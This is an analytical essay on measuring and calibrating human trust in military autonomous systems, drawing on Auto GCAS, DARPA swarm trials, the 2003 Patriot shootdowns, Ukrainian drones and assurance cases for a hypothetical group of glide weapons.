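*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) applies the terms misuse and disuse to military systems. Misuse can kill friendly forces, as it did when Patriot air-defence crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

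Questionnaires, the usual way to measure trust, cannot separate the four cells. Suppose two officers each decide whether to release the four glide weapons in 100 simulated missions, where the weapons would succeed in 80 and fail in 20, mostly because of ridges. Both officers release the weapons 80 times. The first studies the terrain and releases them in 76 of the good missions and 4 of the bad ones. The second decides without looking at the terrain and releases them in 64 good missions and 16 bad ones. The first officer decides correctly 92 times and the second only 68 times, fewer than the 80 correct decisions that would come from releasing the weapons every time. Yet both might rate their trust in the weapons at four out of five on a questionnaire.

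Behaviour is better evidence than questionnaire answers if testers also record whether the system was right at the time. Testers can log when people intervene, how often they check what the system is doing, and which missions they refuse to start. A questionnaire can then help explain the pattern.

Such a study needs errors for people to catch. If the weapons go wrong on one mission in a hundred, an officer might see only one error in a hundred simulated missions, so testers can plant more. An officer who catches all 20 of 20 planted errors probably misses fewer than about 14% of errors of that kind, by the same arithmetic that applies to clean releases. But the miss rate in service could well be higher, because an officer who sees an error in every fifth mission will stay more alert than one who has seen none for months.

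### Pilots and the automatic pull-up

The most relevant field research concerns Auto GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 just before it would hit the ground. Pilots can switch it off, so their trust affects whether it saves lives.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and searched the interview transcripts for common themes. The pilots cared most that the system did not raise false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had experienced in flight, and its familiar wings-level pull-up, which matched their own training. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other as a takeover approaches, and the pilots reported that this helped them anticipate when the system would take over.

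The same display could encourage misuse. Lyons, Ho and colleagues warn that a pilot who can see exactly how much margin remains might fly lower or more aggressively, counting on the system to save him. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. Comparing flight recordings from before and after the system's introduction would test that assumption better than interviews, since few pilots would volunteer that they had become reckless.

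Test pilots also know far more about a new system than the pilots who receive it later. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) therefore began interviewing Air Force F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, which was designed to follow trust over time. Joseph Lyons says in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* that the study aims to recommend ways to improve performance and reduce whatever undermines trust calibration.

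*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analyses a larger survey, of 142 operational F-16 pilots. Pilots who considered the system useful were much more likely to report using it. This finding is useful to anyone introducing such a system, but it does not show whether pilots' trust in the system is well calibrated. The survey does not distinguish a pilot who leaves the system on for every flight and flies prudently from one who leaves it on and takes extra risks because of it.

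Trust also changes during a test programme. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) examine how people gain and lose trust in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The case study covers only normal operations of one aircraft, and most of the researchers work for the company that flies it. The study is a reason to measure reliance repeatedly, but normal flights reveal little about how people respond when the automation fails.

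An F-16 pilot feels each automatic pull-up and can judge at once whether it was necessary. Operators of the four glide weapons would lack that immediate feedback. If D turns toward the northern launcher and both weapons are destroyed a minute later, the operator may never learn whether the turn was a good decision. Without that feedback, even fifty missions may do little to improve the operator's judgement.

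### Trust in air combat software

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put software at the controls of an F-16. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) reports that one of its explicit aims was to "increase trust in combat autonomy" through dogfights in which people and machines work together. Increasing trust helps only if pilots currently trust the software too little, and it makes their reliance worse if they already overestimate the software.

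*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, explains that the programme started with dogfighting because human pilots master basic fighter manoeuvres before they move on to escorting other aircraft or attacking air defences. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because software trained to win dogfights may have learned nothing that helps it escort a bomber. An instructor who passes a student in dogfighting has also watched the student's judgement for months, and expects much of it to carry over to other missions.

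The programme's best-known results, a simulated victory over a human pilot and a series of safe flights, measure the software's performance. The dogfights against crewed F-16s produced one piece of evidence about human behaviour, which is that the safety pilots never switched the software off. But if the software made no dangerous mistakes, that record does not show whether the pilots would have caught one. To find out, testers could give each pilot a second task, such as directing other aircraft, have the software begin an unsafe manoeuvre at a safe height, and measure how soon the pilot looked up and how soon he took over.

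### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme provides the largest field test of one person supervising many vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, report on the final exercise, held in November 2021 at an Army training town at Fort Campbell. Two trained commanders worked in shifts. The commander on duty wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town, and gave orders to a swarm of small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated.

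The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, instead of steering the vehicles. A central program could select nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Adams's employer, Oregon State University, quotes her comparing this to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

The team estimated workload continuously, using sensor recordings for the cognitive, speech, auditory and physical parts and a model for the visual part. The commanders also rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were above the threshold for overload. Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the commander crossed the threshold frequently but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed the missions.

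Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes. The exercise supports the claim that a trained person can deploy such a swarm and complete a mission with it. But all 12,181 estimates came from two people, both members of the team that built the system. Two outsiders with a week of training might have done much worse.

ZME Science reports that overload often came when the commander had to invent a new tactic or reconsider which vehicles should do what, which is also when a mistake is most likely to matter. The 3.2% figure is therefore less reassuring than it would be if overload came at random. If a commander spent 5% of a mission reassigning vehicles and all the overload fell within that time, he would be overloaded for 64% of the time he spent reassigning them.

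The exercise also did not test whether the commander would catch a mistaken identification. Printed tags that the cameras could read easily stood in for enemies, civilians and intelligence, and a look-up table matched each tag to the object it represented. A vehicle could still fail to find a tag, but nobody had to judge whether a lorry was really a missile launcher. A commander of armed vehicles would have to make such judgements on top of the same workload, which might increase it.

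A second team in the programme tested its own system at five urban training ranges over four years. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the team's final exercise as a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. The two teams' experience suggests that group-level commands, more than exceptional talent, let one operator manage so many vehicles.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on how workload changes when a swarm grows or shrinks. Thirty-four volunteers recruited online watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip. The volunteers named its colour and then rated their workload from 1 to 7.

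Accuracy hardly changed when the swarm grew or shrank by two drones. Workload tended to stay higher after the swarm shrank than when its size had been constant, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. With changes of eight drones, that workload pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues interpret the missing pattern as a mental reset after a shock and treat it as support for their third hypothesis. But under that hypothesis, larger changes should have pushed workload further from its normal level, and the differences shrank instead. The reset idea is worth testing in another experiment.

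The volunteers gave no orders and supervised no weapons. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. Their result is still relevant to a group that loses members in combat. A display designer should not assume that losing four of twelve weapons makes the operator's job a third easier.

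### Trust in tools and trust in comrades

These studies treat trust as something that training and good displays can match to performance. Roff and Danks doubt that this is enough for highly autonomous weapons. In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish thin trust, which rests only on predictability, from thick trust, which requires knowing why something will act as it does. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation, and someone who knows a comrade's values and reasons can predict what he will do in a new one.

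On this argument, weapons with enough autonomy fit neither case. They are too unpredictable for thin trust, and because they lack human beliefs and desires, a soldier cannot work out what they will do by asking what he would want in their place. The slides' paradoxical conclusion is that, at least in the near future, more autonomy leads to less trust.

The opposing view is that a weapon remains a tool, so known reliability in known conditions is enough. In *Trust or Bust*, an analysis of 45 articles on military autonomy, Cools and Maathuis (2024) describe the choice as binary. People who consider the weapons tools can settle for reliability and predictability, while those who consider them moral agents will set a higher threshold.

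The tool view is mostly right for the four glide weapons. Their "values" are a ranked list that a planner typed in, and an officer can read every rule that acts on it. An officer who knows that D treats two seconds of silence as a loss needs no insight into character to explain why D turns toward the northern launcher, and can predict trouble near a ridge without having seen it happen. This kind of mechanical explanation gives some of the benefit of thick trust without treating the weapon as a comrade.

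The tool view, however, depends on somebody knowing which conditions apply. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks argues that engineers are good at building systems that work reliably in particular contexts, but not necessarily at building ones that detect when the context has changed. An officer can check the map for ridges before release, but not whether an enemy will start jamming ten minutes later, when only the weapons could detect it. Danks's objection is even stronger for weapons whose rules came from training, because there may be no readable list of priorities to consult.

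Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, which they think may all be necessary: a specialist handler, like the handler of a military dog; joint training with the whole unit; and a development process that leaves everyone understanding the weapons and their uses. Although each glide weapon flies only once, what a handler learns from a simulated copy carries over to the real one because both run the same software. The handler might have to start again after each software update, as a dog handler does after changing dogs.

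### Transparency as part of verification

Lyons, Clark and colleagues propose building this understanding into verification and validation. Designers, testers and users would all check whether the system makes its purpose, limits and reasoning clear. Teams of people and machines would then train together in progressively harder scenarios, and the results would help validate the system.

Their framework covers five kinds of information about the system and its part in a team. Applied to the four glide weapons, it might require the operator to know the following:

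| Kind of information | What the operator should know |
|---|---|
| Intention | The order of the targets, and where a weapon dives if it can reach none of them |
| Environment | The weapons have no terrain map and cannot tell a ridge from a crash |
| Task | Which target each weapon holds, and how old that report is |
| Analysis | Two seconds of silence counts as a loss |
| Teamwork | What a person can still change, and until when |

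The table shows why the proposal has merit. Anyone who read the second and fourth rows together would probably ask what happens behind a ridge, and that question could expose the fault before the first flight. Lyons, Clark and colleagues also want users to train with both good and degraded communications, which would let an operator see the two-second rule go wrong in a simulator. Instructors could slow the first missions down and explain what happened, then withdraw this help as the operator improved.

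Transparency can also lead people to trust a system more than its performance justifies. Lyons, Clark and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot guided people through a virtual building, made navigation errors, and later offered to lead them out in an emergency. People's trust did not recover if the robot explained or apologised straight after the mistake, but it recovered completely if the robot used identical words just before they had to decide whether to follow it, even though its navigation was no better. A display that raised operators' trust in the same way could score well on a questionnaire while increasing misuse, so testers should judge it by whether operators still hold back when the system is wrong.

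The proposal's weakness is that it would validate a system's trustworthiness partly through operators' perceptions, which are evidence about the operators rather than the system. The scenarios are much more valuable if testers score decisions. The article recommends the method but does not test it on a weapon, so how many faults it would find is unknown.

### Supervising a group

Group-level control reduces workload by hiding detail that may include the fault. Adams and colleagues gave their commander a display that combined vehicles carrying out the same tactic into one symbol. If the glide weapons were linked to an operator with a similar display, and B and C both headed for the northern launcher, the display could correctly show that all four weapons had targets even though none was attacking the southern launcher. The display should therefore also show how many targets have a weapon.

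Showing every weapon separately creates a different problem because the operator has to check them one at a time. If each check takes eight seconds, four weapons take 32 seconds and twelve take 96. At 250 metres per second, a weapon flies 24 km in 96 seconds, most of the length of the permitted area. By the time the operator has checked the twelfth weapon, the information about the first is too old to use. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can supervise well enough. Hunt and colleagues point out that fan-out varies so much with the task and the display that no single number applies everywhere.

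An operator who spots the error may still be too late. If the report takes two seconds to appear, the operator takes six to notice the problem and five to decide, and the order takes one more to arrive, the weapon flies 3.5 km in those 14 seconds. It would already have hit a target that was 3 km away when the error began. Requiring the operator to approve each attack would not necessarily help, because an operator who has approved a hundred correct attacks may stop examining them.

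The link may also fail during the mission. Vehicles in the OFFSET exercise needed a clear line of sight to a base station and periodically lost contact. A symbol that has not updated for five seconds may be 1.25 km from the weapon it represents, so the display must show how old each position is. Otherwise a diligent operator could make things worse. Suppose C receives a late message and turns back to the southern launcher while its link to the operator is down. The operator still sees B and C heading north and orders B to go south, so both attack the southern launcher.

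Operator tests for these weapons should include missions in which the right decision is to leave the group alone. An operator who overrides every unexpected move would catch all the errors that testers planted but would be a poor supervisor.

### What the commander relies on

The commander who approves the release usually sees neither the tests nor the display. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine will perform. After release, a commander of the four glide weapons has only indirect control.

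In a statement at United Nations talks, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the United States said that an operator with direct control exercises little judgement when "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". It added that people can also exercise judgement through automation. Both points are sound, but the second holds only if whoever sets the automation's limits understands what it will do within them.

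In the Increment interview, Danks favours a go or no-go decision before launch by a person who can examine both the system and its context, partly because an enemy would try to trigger any off switch that worked in flight. A commander making that decision relies on a document describing the operating envelope, the people who wrote it, and the staff who compare it with the day's terrain and intelligence. If the staff overlook a ridge, the commander may approve a bad release even though the document is accurate.

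Military personnel seem to recognise that they depend on others in this way. Lushenko (2024), in a commentary for Brookings, reports that American service members base their trust in AI partly on regulatory oversight, along with technical specifications and perceived effectiveness. Trust based on oversight can be justified only if the overseers find faults, because a new review board that approved everything might reassure commanders without making any weapon more reliable.

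A programme could test commanders' reliance as directly as it tests operators'. Suppose 40 officers each receive 20 planned missions for the four weapons, ten inside the operating envelope and ten outside it, along with an approval document. For half the officers, the document states that testers have sufficient confidence in the weapons. The other half get a version that also lists the conditions in which performance is poor or uncertain, including high ground between the weapons. If the second group refuses more of the missions outside the envelope and no more of those inside it, the longer document has improved the officers' calibration, but if they refuse more of both, it has only made them more cautious. The trial would expend no weapons, so the programme could run it and revise the document during flight tests.

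## The case for fielding early and learning from use

Proofs, flight tests and trials with officers take months that a force at war may not have. Some American officials would therefore give units autonomous weapons sooner and learn from use which ones work. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command and Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare it. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the department will test systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, then decide which to expand. Project Agincourt's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter quoted by MeriTalk that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that commanders must be able to use them in combat.

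The command has not yet been established. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that West and Strasiser want it to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and a nominee for commander by 7 January. The president can create the command himself, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the buying powers Hegseth described may require legislation.

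The argument for speed rests on three premises: delay costs lives, opponents adapt faster than test cycles, and only combat provides realistic conditions.

### What delay costs

Iranian drones have killed American troops in a war that was seven months old when Hegseth gave his speech, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*. Two days before the speech, Hegseth signed the memorandum that calls for faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. It also requires officials who review requests for these weapons to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a corrected copy dated 5 November, they must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).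 According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

The memorandum does not cover glide bombs. According to the department's release, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, it also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise compromises to public safety. But its reasoning could apply to any weapon, and it corrects a bias toward delay. Officials will face an inquiry if they approve a weapon that sinks a fishing boat, but they will seldom have to answer for aircrews who died flying missions because the weapon was held back for a year. The new rule may create the opposite bias, since the published accounts describe a signed explanation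 for refusing a request but none for approving one.

Suppose crewed aircraft attack a coast 20 times a month, and one aviator dies for every 50 attacks. An average of 2.4 aviators would then die during six more months of testing. The four glide weapons could take over those 120 attacks now. But there is a 30% chance that they contain a fault that testing would have found, and that fault would kill four people in a fishing boat on 1% of releases. Fielding the weapons now would cause an average of 1.44 deaths, so it is better than waiting. If the fault appears on 2% of releases, the average rises to 2.88 deaths and testing is better. A force can take the aviators' death rate from its own records, but it needs tests to estimate the weapons' failure rate. Counting the deaths caused by delay therefore improves the decision only if someone also has a reasonable estimate of the deaths that failures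 would cause.

### Opponents who adapt

Hegseth said Ukraine's lesson is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) had already given selected projects six months to reach a first demonstration by users.

Critics of rushed fielding accept much of this premise. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), Schmidt, Guertin and John Robert agree that forces have to reprogram weapons as quickly as their enemies change tactics. They point to the Navy's update of its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024.

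The two-second rule shows why adaptation matters. If the builders lengthen the limit to five seconds to defeat three-second jamming, the enemy can jam for six. If each repair takes six months to approve and the enemy needs a week to respond, the weapons will nearly always run a rule the enemy has beaten.

But each repair can break something else. Suppose a unit receives nine updates a year, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one such fault in the year is 37%. If automated tests catch four out of five of these faults before release, the chance falls to about 9%. Such tests might run overnight, so an adaptable enemy is a reason to test faster rather than to skip testing. Some requirements, such as the rule that no weapon may strike outside its area, depend little on the enemy's tactics, so testers can check them thoroughly once and recheck them after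 each update.

### Combat as the test

The third premise has much in its favour. No test range has a real enemy who is trying to win, and most public flights of collaborative aircraft have involved digital targets and clear radio contact. West and Strasiser are right that a certificate based on such flights would be weak evidence of how the aircraft would perform in a war. They also promise some care. "Urgency does not excuse imprecision", they wrote in a message to industry reported in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*.

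Their message also says that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems the department expands and which it cuts. Those decisions will depend heavily on how the department measures performance. Suppose one design attacks only when its seeker data show that a target is almost certainly a launcher, and it destroys 70 of 100 launchers. A rival attacks anything that resembles a launcher and destroys 85, along with 12 lorries. The launchers are easy to count because the unit was looking for them. Nobody may ever examine the lorries, in which case the department would expand the worse design.

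The command that fields the weapons may also be the one that tests them. National Law Review predicts that a joint task force for autonomous warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment together. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. The weapons' users know best what they need from them, but a command that has staked its reputation on rapid fielding would be judging whether it had fielded too soon.

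### Fielding faster than anyone can assess

Schmidt and Guertin argue that the Pentagon can already field software-based weapons faster than it can test them realistically. They cite a 2024 Defense Science Board study that found the gap widening. The problem is worst for connected systems, because each may pass its own tests and still fail when working with the others. The Navy's Project Overmatch fielded a capability quickly through over-the-air updates, but checking that it worked with other systems at scale proved slow and complex. Large exercises could expose such problems, but they are expensive, and services often cut them to save time or money.

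They also describe how a late simulator delayed testing of the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon needed the simulator to judge the aircraft in combat scenarios that would be too costly or dangerous to fly, but the first attempt to build it failed and had to be restarted. By the time it was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft. The faults testers found could still be corrected, but the repairs cost more than they would have earlier, and units had flown with the faults in the meantime.

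Schmidt and Guertin's remedies include automated tests and counting sound developmental test results toward operational findings. They warn that most of the automated tools are still immature and cannot yet replace experienced testers. Their paper is more convincing about the difficulty of testing than about the harm from skipping it, since it gives few counts of fielded systems that failed. Both have directed the Pentagon's operational test office, so they are naturally sympathetic to its work.

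Hegseth shrank that office in May 2025. Congress created it in 1983 to approve test plans for major weapons and to report on the results independently of the people who buy them. His order reduced its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. It expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

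The effects are hard to establish from public evidence. The office still published an annual report for 2025, but a shorter list of problems in such a report could mean either that weapons have improved or that fewer people are looking. A better measure would be the number of serious faults found by units after fielding that an operational test should have caught. Schmidt and Guertin object mainly to the timing, because the department reduced the number of testers before the tools meant to replace them were ready.

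### Gradual fielding

Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, take a position between these two. They argue from the ethics of preparing for war that a state may develop such weapons but must test them rigorously before deploying them, and in many cases should deploy them only gradually. They quote Wojton and colleagues, who describe two ways to do this. Under graded autonomy, a force slowly raises the risk of the tasks it lets a system do unsupervised, as a hospital does with a junior doctor. Under limited capability fielding, it certifies only some of the system's functions at first and continues to test the rest.

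For the four glide weapons, a first stage might allow releases only over open water, against fixed targets far from shipping, and switch off the play that replaces a lost weapon. A second stage would restore that play once testers had jammed the data link and seen the group respond correctly. Only a third stage would allow releases along a coast with ridges.

Each stage needs evidence about whatever it adds, since trouble-free releases over open water don't show how the weapon would perform around ridges. The early releases would still provide measurements of navigation errors and lost messages. The comparison with a junior doctor is also limited, because nobody can step in after a glide weapon's release the way a senior doctor can during an operation. People can supervise only by choosing the conditions beforehand or studying what happened afterwards.

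The main practical objection is that an enemy will put its launchers where the weapons may not go. The force would then gain little from the weapons and learn little about them, and commanders would press for a wider envelope. The force can prepare by deciding in advance what evidence will justify each stage and who may approve it. Otherwise it is likely to widen the envelope whenever a battle goes badly.

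Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum similarly directs officials to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. This is close to gradual fielding if an approval lapses unless new evidence supports it. Renewing an approval simply because nothing has visibly gone wrong would make it early fielding with added administrative steps.

Regan and Davidovic warn that if one state appears to be rushing toward a decisive advantage, others may field their own weapons without adequate tests, a concern the American debate mostly leaves out. They advise against language that encourages fear of such an advantage. West and Strasiser use such language when they promise a "new generational advantage," although rivals probably respond more to what the United States builds than to how its officials describe it.

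### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects and can launch interceptors automatically. By 2003, the Army had used it for about two decades, so it is a fair test of how much a force learns from using a weapon.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment.

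The British board of inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types that exist worldwide, but narrower criteria based on the threat from Iraq would have been safer. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

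The next day, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for a threat and fired on it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the operators were seeing false ballistic missile tracks, which may have come from interference between Patriot radars placed unusually close together. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. If interference was the cause, the false tracks arose from interaction between systems, and a test of a single battery would not have produced them.

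In 2005, the Defense Science Board credited Patriot with substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 2003 Iraq war, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it defended. The Board also found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, that air-defence units did not share enough information, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged.

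Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,500. To rule out a rate that high before the war, testers would have needed about 61,000 sorties without a shootdown, more than any test programme could have flown. Supporters of early fielding can fairly argue that testing alone would not have measured this risk.

But testers could discover the problem without measuring the rate. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for many years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft, and that the Army had not adequately corrected this through software or training. The Defense Science Board also noted that the identification problem had appeared in many training exercises. Two decades of service had not led the Army to repair either fault. The loss of the Tornado did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18 ten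 days later, which involved a different false classification. Tests and use had each produced warnings that the Army failed to act on, so the case counts against the simpler claims of both sides.

Combat results can be misleading. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army at first claimed that Patriot had succeeded against about 80% of the Iraqi missiles it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, but it later lowered both figures. In 1992, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. Too few records existed to tell whether the other engagements had succeeded or failed.

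### What Ukraine shows so far

Drones in Ukraine provide the largest body of recent combat experience. Many small attack drones now carry software that can follow a target through the last part of the flight after a pilot selects it, so the drone can still hit if jamming cuts the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in a 2025 report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare that this raises the chance of hitting the target from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

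The software very plausibly raises the success rate, because it removes a known cause of failure. The size of the claimed improvement is much less certain, because a success rate depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 crash or lose contact before a pilot can select a target, and 45 of the remaining 60 hit. The unit can truthfully report a success rate of 75% after target selection or 45% overall. Skilled pilots may also receive the new software first, in which case part of the improvement comes from their skill.

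There is less evidence about drones that coordinate with one another. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones, which worked out among themselves when each would strike. This is good evidence that small groups can coordinate in a real war. But the count doesn't show how many uses succeeded, and even 100 uses without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about 3%. These uses also provide little evidence about larger groups or about weapons that have to divide targets among themselves while an enemy jams their links.

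Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Units publish videos of hits, companies describe their successes to customers, and both sides have military reasons to hide failures. Near misses are even harder to detect, because a video of a destroyed vehicle does not show whether two drones had briefly chosen it. Even a hundred videos of hits cannot establish that a fault is rare. Failures are more informative when they do come out, because one well-documented case can be enough to show that a fault exists.

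### Data that would make use count

A force that wants to learn from use has to decide what to record before the first release. For the four glide weapons, it would need at least the following:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every planned release, including cancelled ones | Nobody can calculate a failure rate, or see which missions commanders avoided |
| The exact software version, target list and enabled plays | Results from different weapons get added together |
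| Terrain, weather and measured jamming | A good record over open water passes for a good record everywhere |
| Each weapon's messages and changes of target | Lucky successes look the same as correct decisions |
| Monitor alarms, double assignments and flights close to the boundary | Near misses disappear |
| What each weapon hit, according to someone outside the unit | Wrong targets count as hits, or do not count at all |

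Collecting the messages would be fairly easy. If each weapon broadcasts 200 bytes twice a second, all four together produce about half a megabyte in a five-minute flight, which the launching aircraft could record while it stays in range. The builders would have to add to each broadcast the weapon's current target and which of the other weapons it counts as lost. Finding out what the weapons hit is much harder, since it may require a drone or satellite to photograph the area and people with time to study the pictures.

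The missions with gaps in these records will also be the ones most likely to have gone wrong, because jamming and ridges block the recorder's radio as well as the links between the weapons. Suppose a unit makes 100 releases, has full records for 70 and finds no failures among those 70. An analyst who drops the 30 incomplete records would report no failures, although counting them as unknown would put the number anywhere from 0 to 30.

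The force also needs a rule for stopping. Before fielding, it could decide to suspend use after one strike outside the area, or three double assignments in 50 releases, until engineers have found the cause. Someone outside the unit and the company should hold the records and have the authority to apply the rule. Hegseth's memorandum gives every obstacle to approval an owner, a deadline and a route to higher officials. A programme that relies on learning from use could do the same for every unexplained result.

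## Combining the evidence into a decision to certify

The authority deciding whether to approve the four glide weapons will receive proofs, simulator results, flight data and operator trials, none of which covers everything a commander needs to know. Engineers can organise this material in an assurance case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them, following *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016).

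The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* calls this argument a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For example, 30 test weapons all landing within 200 m of their aim points is evidence that weapon B will stay inside its permitted area. The warrant is that GPS reception on the day of the attack will be about as good as it was on the range. Enemy jamming can make the warrant false even though the test results are still correct.

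### A case for the four weapons

The top claim might read: "The group of four, running software version 7, is safe enough to release over open water against fixed targets, when the enemy cannot jam the data link." Version 7 still contains the two-second rule, which three seconds of jamming would defeat, so the builders limit the claim to conditions without such jamming. They then divide the claim into four sub-claims.

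| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Assumption | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon strikes outside the permitted area | Proof of the aim-point check; flight measurements of position error | The error stays below 300 m | GPS jamming or a damaged wing |
| The weapons engage only listed target types | Seeker tests on pictures withheld from the builders; live drops near similar objects | The test objects resemble those on the real coast | Decoys and civilian objects that no tester included |
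| If one radio fails, the group still attacks three listed targets | Exhaustive search of a model; a drop with one radio switched off | Radios fail one at a time | A shared fault that silences several radios |
| The crew can stop the attack on any target until that target's weapon leaves the aircraft | Ground tests of the cancel command; trials with crews | Cancelling a weapon also cancels its target | The other weapons' rule for replacing a lost weapon |

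Of the sub-claims that might be true, the second has the weakest support. An error-free test on 300 pictures of lorries would rule out an error rate above 1%, but only for lorries that look like those in the pictures.

The fourth sub-claim is false. Suppose the crew has released B, C and D when a report arrives that an ambulance has stopped beside the radar, A's target. The crew switches A off and keeps it on the aircraft. After two seconds without a message from A, the other weapons count it as lost, and D turns to attack the radar. Ground tests that checked only whether A stayed on the aircraft would have missed this. The builders could correct the claim by saying that the crew can stop the attack only until the *first* weapon leaves. They could also program A to broadcast from the aircraft that its target is cancelled, but the other weapons might not receive the message.

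Writing down the assumption was enough to find this fault, which is a good reason to build the case while the design can still change. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends developing the case and the design together.

Once the builders have corrected the fourth sub-claim, the authority still has to judge how well the four support the top claim. An assessor who is 95% sure of each sub-claim may be only 80% sure that all four are true, because in the worst case the four 5% doubts do not overlap and add up to 20%. All the evidence also depends on the weapons carrying version 7, and an improper software load spoiled Golden Horde's first drop. If there is a 2% chance of a wrong load, more seeker tests will not reduce it. The guidebook lists calculating overall confidence among the method's difficulties, and the authority would probably lose more information than it gained from a single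 percentage on the cover.

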